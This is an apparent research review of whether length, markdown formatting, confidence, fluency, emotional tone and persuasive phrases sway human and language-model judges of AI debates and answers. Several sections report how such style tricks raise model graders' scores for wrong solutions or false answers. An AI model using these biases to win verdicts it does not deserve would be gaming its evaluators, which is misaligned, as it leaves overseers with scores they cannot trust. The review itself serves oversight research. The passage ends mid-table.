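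Screening the debates with six language models also inflates the estimate, though the published verdicts suggest that the filter was fairly loose. The models gave 384 verdicts on the 64 manipulated debates, and 97 of these differed from the same model's verdict on the plain version. A debate passed if even one model changed its verdict, which could easily happen by chance, and 38 of the debates passed with only one change. Many ineffective rewrites may therefore have passed, which would limit the inflation. Its size depends on how many versions the researchers discarded and on how far the same manipulations sway both people and models.

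The estimate is probably also higher because the opponent could not answer the manipulated wording. Even the manipulated side's rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opposing claim, not the opponent's actual words. Courtroom research gives some reason to think a reply would help. In the mock-jury experiment *Individual versus group decision making*, cross-examination that exposed the flaws in a weak expert's evidence made jurors better at telling it from strong evidence, partly because it improved their deliberations. However, earlier experiments on the same question had conflicting results, and a judge reading alone cannot deliberate with others.

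The judges also had little besides presentation to go on. About 52% of the 369 picked the right side, hardly better than chance. In Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges could rely on verified quotes, human judges were wrong only 12% of the time. Style can sway a verdict most when the evidence leaves the judge undecided, so the 8.6-point effect is probably larger than the same manipulations would produce in debates that judges usually get right.

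Other features of the experiment could lead it to understate the manipulations' effect. An automated judge had to give both sides at least 27 out of 30 for debating quality, so the manipulated side faced a fluent, well-organized opponent. A clumsier opponent might have done worse. The debaters also followed written instructions for each manipulation and knew nothing about the individual judge. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts could find tactics that work better.

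The preregistered plan called for excluding people who failed an attention check, but it didn't specify the reading-speed limit that removed 29 people. Removing these fast readers could have increased the measured shift if people who skim answer at random, or decreased it if they rely more on style.

The study used only four stories, and the interval understates the uncertainty this creates. The researchers calculated it by resampling judges and not stories, so it leaves out how much the effect varies between stories. Accuracy ranged from 72% in the quarterback story to 29% in one about a stolen briefcase, but these differences in difficulty shouldn't bias the estimate, because each story had as many debates with side A manipulated as with side B.

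### Other human experiments

No other experiment appears to manipulate one side's style in an AI debate and measure people's verdicts. The larger human studies of debate varied other things. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had 507 participants and varied the debate protocol, the judges' prior beliefs and the number of people judging together. Both debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues also compared judges with different prior beliefs, and examined which persuasion strategies the models used on them. Because the models chose their own strategies, the study can't show how well the same arguments would have done without them.

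*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer in design, but its judge is a language model. Two advocates argue a hard legal question before the judge, and the researchers compare the effect of an argument's legal content with that of its rhetorical form.

Mock trials provide the closest evidence from people, although most leave out the opposing advocate. Hahn and Clayton (1996), in *Effects of Attorney Presentation Style, Attorney Gender, and Juror Gender*, showed 135 students a video of a defence attorney questioning a witness either passively or aggressively, and the aggressive attorneys won more verdicts. In *Words Matter*, online participants read one attorney's closing statement in a civil case. Varying how abstract and how positive its language was changed their ratings of liability and, slightly less, their verdicts, but didn't significantly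 change how credible they found the attorney.

In Wood's *Decision-making in Civil Litigation* (2014), participants watched a videotaped civil trial in which each attorney was either credible or not, and the plaintiff's evidence was either strong or ambiguous. A credible plaintiff's attorney made a finding of liability more likely when the evidence was strong and the defence attorney lacked credibility, and also when the evidence was ambiguous and the defence attorney was credible. How much one side gained from its presentation therefore depended on both the evidence and the opponent's presentation. Liu and colleagues manipulated only one side at a time, so their experiment can't show whether the effects would cancel out if both debaters used the same tactics.

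## Do longer and better-formatted answers win?

In Liu and colleagues' human debates, the longer side gained about 11 points, but it also gave an extra reason, so the gain may not come from length alone. Khan and colleagues had a similar problem two years earlier with a language model as the judge. They tested critique-and-refinement, in which one model criticizes a draft argument and the debater then rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more debates but were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the criticism had improved the arguments or only lengthened them.

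### The word-limit tournament

Khan and colleagues tested length directly in a tournament over 291 of the story questions. The six debaters were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, each in three versions told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings. The researchers show the ratings only in a chart, but call the increase notable and attribute it to a bias towards length.

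Some of the rise may have been deserved. A debater with 300 words has room for more quotes and a fuller rebuttal than one with 100, and Khan and colleagues concede that the bias is hard to separate from argument quality. If the extra words carried useful evidence, they should have helped the correct side more. The Elo ratings can't show whether they did, because each rating pools the debates in which a debater held the true answer with those in which it held the false one.

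The researchers imposed word limits so that a new prompt or protocol couldn't look better just by producing more text. Models are poor at counting words, and Claude sometimes wrote 70 more than requested, so they asked debaters for 100 words and discarded any argument under 70 or over 150. They also limited critics to two bullet points, because debaters who received five tried to act on all of them and ignored the word limit.

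An argument of 150 words is still more than twice as long as one of 70. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to pick the most persuasive of up to 32 drafts, so its bias towards length may have pushed arguments towards the 150-word end of the range. Training debaters and critics against such a judge would likewise reward them for writing more.

In a pilot with 32 questions, they also had human judges read debates with arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words. Across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, including this pilot, people judged between 86% and 92% of the non-interactive debates correctly, which leaves little room for a large effect of length on accuracy. Both debaters always had the same word limit, so the pilot couldn't show whether people side with the debater who writes more. Of 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, nine found longer arguments easier to judge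 and six saw no difference.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, also gave both sides the same word limit, but varied it from 30 to 300 words. Five small open models judged one-round debates in which one side explained the true answer neutrally and the other argued forcefully for a false one. For most of the judges, confident wrong verdicts were rarest at 90 to 120 words, and for some they became more common again at 300. Very short limits may leave too little room to explain the truth. However, only the false side was instructed to persuade, so a longer limit gave it more room for persuasion while giving the true side more room for explanation.

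### How judge models have changed

GPT-4-Turbo's preference was typical of its time. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that reward models scored longer responses higher even when the extra text was no more helpful, and that GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two comparable answers.

Newer judges differ more from one another. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models in the spring of 2025 on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded a short answer without adding any facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. In 25 others, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version really was better. The bias score for the expanded pairs is

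share of verdicts for the longer answer − share of verdicts for the shorter answer.

It runs from −1 to +1, and a tie counts for neither side.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026, including Soumik's five and newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that experts have compared, the correlation between the difference in two answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model.

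| Judge | Bias score for longer answers (Soumik) | Chose the complete answer over the cut one (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.004 |

Llama and the two Gemini models look biased in one test and unbiased in the other. The choice of answer pairs probably explains part of the conflict. Soumik's expanded pairs differ in little besides length, while MT-Bench answers also differ in correctness and relevance. Those differences may outweigh a preference for length unless the answers are close in quality.

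The correlations are also suspiciously small. Better answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length, and in 2,391 comparisons chance alone would typically produce one of about 0.02. The near-zero values may therefore come partly from how the researchers calculated them. Norman and colleagues don't claim that the bias has gone, and they used a single prompt, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that have it.

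The prompt can change the scores a good deal. When Soumik told the judges to analyse the answers step by step, GPT-4o's score for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.04 is a margin of two verdicts, so the smallest scores can't be distinguished from zero. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so the test is a less clean measure of preference for length.

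Some newer reward models favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this by making correct solutions to school mathematics problems two or three times longer without changing the answer. DeBERTa, an older reward model, picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 84% of the time when the correct one was verbose and 50% when it was concise. All four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest gap, at 81% for concise solutions and 56% for verbose ones. A debater facing such a judge could lose by explaining a correct answer at too much length.

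### Information, effort and buried errors

A longer answer might win because judges want the information in it, because they take its length as a sign of effort, or because the length hides a mistake. Experimenters who change an answer should see different results depending on which explanation is right.

| Change | If judges want information | If judges reward apparent effort | If length hides errors |
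| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pad a correct answer with nothing new | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| Cut real content from a correct answer | Loss | Loss | No change |
| Pad a wrong answer around its error | No gain | Gain | Gain |

Soumik's pairs test model judges on the first two rows. All five judges usually chose the complete answer over the one with content removed, so they respond to missing content. Llama and the Gemini models also favoured longer answers that added no facts, which a preference for more information can't explain.

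Most of the evidence on human judges comes from ratings of ordinary chatbot answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), differences in the length of answers to research questions were associated with a 21.4-point change in how often people preferred a response, while differences in content, as the researchers modelled them, had no significant effect. But in the human preferences examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), longer responses were only slightly more likely to win.

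People may prefer longer answers because they like detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had more weight in participants' ratings than any of the qualities they were asked about in a survey, which never mentioned length. About 24% of participants asked a chatbot for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect what people wanted, and not just an automatic preference for long text.

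People can want detail and still be poor at recognizing quality. In the original pairs of *JudgmentBench* (2026), always choosing the longer output would have picked the better one 99.3% of the time, but the human annotators picked it only 66.9% of the time. The researchers then regenerated outputs so that the worse one was longer, and asked annotators to judge the same pairs again. If length adds L to the preference for the better output and everything else adds Q, that preference should fall from Q + L to Q − L, so L is half the fall. The researchers warn that L isn't pure bias, since the longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and regenerating a text can change its quality.

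More informative answers can also mislead judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies models that compare answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell almost to chance. A judge that picked the more informative answer 95% of the time, whether or not it matched the image, would be right about 66% of the time on the original data and 50% on the changed data. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred responses to clinical questions were longer, and that stronger preference was associated with worse scores on safety-critical criteria.

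The idea that length signals effort comes partly from human writing. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, longer replies tend to receive more upvotes, and *WorldPM* (2025) attributes this to the greater effort, and potentially higher quality, that length usually indicates. A language model can write 300 words as easily as 100, so the length of its answer tells a reader little about effort. The cleanest test would show judges the same text and vary only what they are told about the work behind it, but no one appears to have run this test on AI answers. People may well distrust explicit claims of effort. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), an experiment with 99 people, participants commented that concise answers raised their trust and that an assistant's claim to have "thought long and deeply" lowered it. Their trust ratings, however, did not differ significantly between types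 of response.

The best evidence that length raises trust without improving judgment comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 179 people read a model's answers to difficult questions and judged how likely each was to be right. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a nine-word statement of how sure the model was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with no explanation.

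Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that a person rated a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Long explanations therefore raised trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. This is evidence against the idea that people were extracting useful information, but it fits both the effort and hidden-error hypotheses. The explanations came from older models, but the judges were people, so the result is less dated than the tests of GPT-4. In a preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations also made people rely more on wrong answers, though less so when the explanation contradicted itself. An opponent in a debate could point out such contradictions.

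Only one of these experiments planted errors in AI answers and compared how often people caught them at different lengths. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 working professionals 15 AI answers to reasoning exercises, seven of them with a wrong conclusion. Participants rejected 25% of the wrong answers that were short, 54% of those of medium length and 31% of those that were long. If length only hid errors, the short answers should have been the easiest to reject.

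The study is too small to settle much, with only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length. An unusually easy exercise could have produced the peak at the middle length. The longest answer was only 150 words, the most that Khan and colleagues allowed for a single argument. Friedman and colleagues also put every error in the final conclusion, after correct reasoning, so the study didn't test errors in the middle of a long passage.

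### Markdown, headings, lists and bold text

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because the same words can appear with or without it. Soumik took answers to 50 questions and presented each in both plain prose and markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The bias score is calculated as for length, with the markdown version in place of the longer answer. A score of +0.76 could mean that a judge chose markdown 88% of the time and plain prose 12%, or markdown 80% and plain prose 4%, with the rest ties.

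To check whether markdown simply reads better, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | Bias score for markdown, all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose plain prose, 30 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
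| Two people | not measured | 57% | 43% |

The human figure rests on 60 verdicts, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 70%. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who had clicked "Response 1" every time. Two people, one of them the study's author, can't establish what readers in general prefer. But their verdicts show that a near-unanimous preference for markdown isn't inevitable, and the rates for all four biased judges are above the interval.

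The two annotators always picked a side, whereas Llama and GPT-4o sometimes called a tie. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the annotators. Markdown seems to have had a larger advantage in these 30 pairs than in the full set. Llama's bias score on them works out at +0.70, against +0.40 overall, so the gap between judges and people may be smaller on the other pairs.

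Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable, because structure helps readers follow technical material. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both scored +1.00 on mathematics questions, meaning they chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini scored +0.25 and Claude scored 0.00.

Much larger human samples come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In 2024 the group that ran it began to adjust its rankings for length, headings, bold text and lists (LMSYS, 2024). The regression estimates a strength for each model and a weight for each style feature. In a later version, reported in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the weights were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Length counted about eight times as much as headings, although the comparison depends on how the regression scales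 each feature. The site's operators, now called Arena, note that the analysis is observational. A model may write longer answers with more headings on questions where it has more information to give.

No debate experiment appears to have compared formatted arguments with plain ones. Asking for step-by-step analysis reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but the same instruction made GPT-4o favour longer answers. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging. In a debate, a program could strip the headings, bullets and bold type from both sides without changing the wording, whereas a word limit can force a debater to drop evidence.

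## Do confident, fluent or emotional arguments win?

Confidence sways judges more reliably than fluency or emotion does, mainly because judges mark down arguments that sound unsure. Fluent prose makes little difference to current AI judges, and emotional language often hurts the side that uses it. In most of the experiments, though, the judge rated single answers or compared finished ones, so no opponent could point out that a confident claim was wrong.

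### Confidence and human judges

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in a cautious tone, in an authoritative tone or with no instruction about tone. Paid raters, who could use Wikipedia or Google, marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

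| Tone requested | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported errors three times as often in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. The experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also checked only about 60 answers for each style, so their percentages could easily be off by ten points. But the difference in length can't explain why raters reported fewer errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found more.

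Raters may have been somewhat better at spotting errors than the table suggests. Hosking and colleagues used the most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one rater in four noticed was not counted. A panel of debate judges that decides by vote would also ignore errors that only a minority of judges saw.

Confident wording matters much less when people can check an answer against a reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, asked nine people to mark answers as right or wrong this way. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and answers with phrases of certainty, and 87.0% for hedged ones. Debate judges have no reference answer, so Hosking and colleagues' raters are more comparable to them.

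Results for people who act on advice are weaker. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, participants got 40.4% of problems right when an AI gave wrong advice with high confidence and 45.1% when it did so with low confidence. The problems differed between conditions, and the test of whether confidence changed the effect of wrong advice fell just short of significance (p = .066).

### What happens once a confident speaker is wrong

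In a debate, an opponent can expose errors, and psychologists have studied how exposure changes trust. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment about two witnesses to an accident. Each witness was right about one fact and wrong about another. One sounded sure both times, while the other sounded unsure about the fact she got wrong. Both then gave more testimony with equal confidence, and the participants chose whom to believe.

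Adults believed the witness who had sometimes been unsure but whose confidence was well calibrated, meaning that it tracked her accuracy. Children aged five and six believed the witness who had always sounded sure, and so did adults under cognitive load, whose attention was partly taken up. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* similarly concludes from work by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun that calibration is a better guide to credibility than confidence.

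People also correct too little for overconfidence. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants discounted advisers who were generally overconfident, but by much less than would have been optimal.

These results give some reason to expect debate to make confidence less persuasive. Suppose the wrong side insists that "the text leaves no doubt" the pilot was afraid, and the opponent produces a verified quote in which he calmly orders the crew to turn back. The wrong side's earlier certainty should then count against it. But participants in the witness experiment learned for certain who had been wrong, while a debate judge often has only the opponent's word for it. A judge following six speeches about a story they haven't read may also have little attention to spare, like the adults who stayed with the confident witness.

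### Confidence and model judges

Lee and colleagues gave five judge models 823 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. They added a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty to one answer and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

| Judge | No phrases | Right answer hedged | Wrong answer hedged | Right answer made confident | Wrong answer made confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
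| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 95.1% |

With every judge, hedging hurt whichever answer contained it. Phrases of certainty also hurt a little. They modified plain facts, which produced sentences such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds" that a careful human editor would also mark down.

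Verdicts shifted against a hedged answer by 4 points for GPT-4o and 24 points for Llama 3 8B, averaged over both sides. In log-odds the shifts were 0.61 and 1.45, so the smaller model was about two and a half times as sensitive to hedging, rather than six times.

The judge models penalized hedging even when they were given the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form and 73.7% after the researchers added a hedge. Hedging hardly affected people's judgments on the same task with similar material.

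All five models are now old, but models from 2026 do the same. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged one, with instructions not to change the claims or evidence. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers also made versions with features typical of native and non-native English, which bear on fluency.

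Many pairs of versions got equal scores. A debate judge has to pick a side, so the margin columns below split ties evenly and show how far above 50% the win rate of the confident or native-like version would then be.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Margin for confident | Native-like scored higher | Non-native-like scored higher | Margin for native-like |
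| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | +6 | 17% | 14% | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | +17 | 19% | 21% | −1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | +4.5 | 33% | 32% | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | +21.5 | 24% | 19% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | +13 | 19% | 17% | +1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | +18 | 37% | 34% | +1.5 |

All six preferences for the confident version are statistically significant. Claude would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged one. Gemini's margin is small partly because its scores are noisy. Across ten reviews of the same paper, they varied more than twice as much as Claude's.

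Most of the effect comes from models penalizing hedging. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also edited hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" that stress certainty) separately and tested three of the models. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three, while removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for fact-checking in an appendix. Hedged wording significantly shifted a model's confidence in a claim, and boosted wording had a weaker effect.

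The hedged rewrites changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did, which may partly explain this. The original papers had only 1.5 hedges per thousand words, which left few to remove. The confident versions had 0.8 and the hedged versions had 13.6. A paper with nine times the usual number of hedges also reads as if its authors doubt their results, so a lower score isn't obviously a mistake. Adding a hedge weakens the claim by the test that Chen and colleagues used.

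Penalizing hedges can hurt the more accurate debater. One who writes that the ship was "probably" leaking fuel may be reporting the evidence accurately, while an opponent states a false answer without the hedge. When Lee and colleagues hedged the right answer and made the wrong one sound certain, Llama 3 8B chose correctly 52.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when the right answer sounded certain and the wrong one was hedged. For GPT-4o the figures were 90.3% and 94.8%. Training on such verdicts would teach both debaters to stop hedging. Neither would then gain an advantage by sounding confident, but the judge would lose an honest signal of how strong the evidence is.

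### Fluency

Psychologists have proposed that people mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in a text, for a sign of truth. In an experiment published in 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as expected from guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often.

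Most research on fluency and truth uses repetition, since a statement people have seen before is easier to process. Dechêne and colleagues' (2010) meta-analysis of 51 studies found that repetition raised truth ratings by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and the effect has replicated many times. The color effect rests on far fewer experiments and seems to depend on contrast between statements. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found that easy-to-read statements were rated truer when they followed hard-to-read ones. If contrast matters, fluency should have the most influence in a debate where one side writes noticeably worse than the other.

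A related idea, that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully, has failed to replicate. Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the best-known experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the type had no effect on how often people solved tricky maths problems. This suggests that printing debates in a hard-to-read font would not make judges more careful.

Scientific abstracts are somewhat closer to arguments than trivia statements are. In an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, reviewers rated abstracts lower when they were in non-native-like English than when the same content was in native-like English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues present the result as preliminary.

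Model judges barely reacted to the same kind of change. The effect of native-like writing ranged from −1 to +2.5 points, and none of the six differences was significant. The rewrites did differ enough to sway a biased judge. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 favored the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other, Claude 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. Without that instruction, reviews praised the presentation of native-like papers more often, but this barely affected the scores.

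Native-like English is only a rough stand-in for fluency, though. By a standard readability formula, the native-like versions were slightly harder to read than the others because they had longer sentences or more complex words. Both versions came from a strong language model and contained no errors. Debaters built on strong models will usually write about equally well too, so the comparison is more relevant to debate than to the psychology of fluency.

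Fluency may affect model judges differently from human ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research by Wataoka and colleagues on why models prefer their own answers, which found that judge models favor text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. If this holds in debate, a debater that writes like the judge model would have an advantage that human readers might not notice.

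### Emotional tone and human judges

The largest body of human evidence concerns fear appeals, messages that warn of harm unless people act. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 articles and found that fear appeals increased persuasion, measured by attitudes, intentions and behavior, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. After a fear appeal, the average person was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

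We can learn little from this about factual debates. A campaign against smoking tries to change what people do, and a frightening message usually informs people about the danger as well as scaring them, but a debater who gets emotional about a stolen necklace adds no such information.

Courtroom research is closer to the debate setting, but its findings are more mixed. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, cites some studies in which emotion helped a speaker win over jurors and others in which excessive or performative emotion backfired. Jurors may take displayed emotion as a sign of guilt.

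### Emotional tone and model judges

Model judges often penalise answers written in an emotional tone. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven ordinary judge models and eight typed decision models, a new kind that returns a probability for each option instead of writing out a verdict. The test used 150 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, rewrote one answer in each pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

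Typical decision models preferred the clearer answer 99% of the time when it was written plainly, but 42% of the time after the emotional rewrite. The ordinary judge models from 2026 were affected at least as much as those from 2024.

The 57-point drop is the largest number in this section, but it overstates the effect of tone alone. The angry answer to one sum begins "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and the judges had been told to consider helpfulness. Anger made that answer less helpful and probably less clear, and clarity had been its only advantage. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also found that which rewrite a judge saw accounted for 90% of the variation in flipped verdicts among the ordinary models, so some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. Because both answers were correct, the test can't show that emotion makes a judge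 accept a false one.

Wu simulated jurors with 20 models, which gave verdicts on 500 invented criminal cases with and without a statement from the defendant. The statements asked for sympathy, expressed remorse or justified what the defendant had done. Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, but by at most 0.6 on a severity scale from 0 to 15. The statements contained reasons as well as feeling, so a juror might also have become harsher because the excuse was weak.

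In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), positive emotional context raised seven models' ratings of how acceptable an action was, and negative context lowered them. The shifts were larger in smaller models. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

### Persuasive phrases in wrong maths solutions

Maths solutions make a useful test because persuasive language can't change whether they are correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes to questions from six benchmarks. They added one of seven kinds of persuasive language without changing the mathematics, and 14 judge models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

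Only the flattery, reciprocity and pity techniques are emotional appeals. The table covers the four judges for which the paper gives full results, each on six benchmarks, so there are 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | What it appeals to | Cases with a higher score | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | The grader's past judgments | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
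| Reciprocity | The effort behind the solution | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The grader's role | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The grader's good judgment | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Other people's agreement | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer's difficulties | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues emphasize how much scores rose when a technique worked, which leaves out every case where it backfired. Over all 24 cases, pity lowered scores and flattery did almost nothing. Even the strongest technique, consistency, added only about 0.11 points to a wrong solution that would otherwise score 3.5 out of 5. The high score without persuasion is a bigger failure than the increase.

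Larger models were no more resistant to the techniques. GPT-4o gave altered solutions higher scores in more cases than its smaller version did, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in more cases than the 8B version. Two techniques together had more effect than one, and raised the scores given by one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, by as much as 10.6% on one benchmark. The researchers compared each altered solution only with the original, not with a version containing a neutral extra sentence, so some of the smaller score changes may come from adding any text at all.

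The same Qwen model also compared pairs of solutions, which is closer to judging a debate. Without persuasion, solution A won 36% of comparisons, solution B won 41%, and the rest were ties. With an appeal to consistency, A won 42% and B won 40.5%. If ties are split evenly, A gained about 3 points. A gained 2.5 points with an appeal to reciprocity and lost about 2 with an appeal to pity. These figures come from 100 questions, too few to reliably distinguish such small effects from chance.

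Prompting gave only partial protection. Hwang and colleagues told the Qwen judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution. This reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it more easily swayed, because it repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning. The researchers tested both prompts with one judge and one benchmark.

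### A persuasive false answer against a neutral true one

In their one-round debates, Agarwal and Khanna told the side with the false answer to use emotionally charged language and admit no doubt. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

They call the share of verdicts for the false answer the persuasion override rate. A second measure gives more weight to mistakes that the judge was sure about:

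(sum of the judge's confidence over wrong verdicts) / (sum of its confidence over all verdicts).

The weighted error rate weights each answer by the judge's confidence, which is its own rating of how sure it is multiplied by the probability it assigns to its choice. If a judge gets three questions in ten wrong, its plain error rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 on each of those three and 0.6 on each of the seven it gets right, its weighted error rate is 2.7/(2.7 + 4.2), or 39%.

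Agarwal and Khanna show the weighted rates only in charts and give no overall percentage for how often each judge was fooled. They say that confident mistakes were fairly common, even for the larger models. Most judges did worse on ordinary questions than on questions designed to trick a model, perhaps because nothing in an ordinary question prompted caution.

The lack of a control is a bigger problem than the missing percentages. No condition gave both sides a neutral explanation, so the rate includes mistakes the judge would have made anyway. There may have been many, because the questions were about popular misconceptions and the models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters. For example, a judge might answer that sharks can't get cancer even without a vivid argument for it. The judge and debaters were also the same model, so they had the same gaps in knowledge, and the true side had no second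 turn to reply. The experiment shows that small models can choose a vivid false answer over a dull true one, but not how much the vividness contributed.

### Ranking the three features

| Feature | Size with model judges | Size with people | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 4.5 to 21.5 points for a confident paper over a hedged one | Raters reported errors in 2% of authoritative answers and 7% of cautious ones | Best: controlled rewrites and current models, but one older human experiment |
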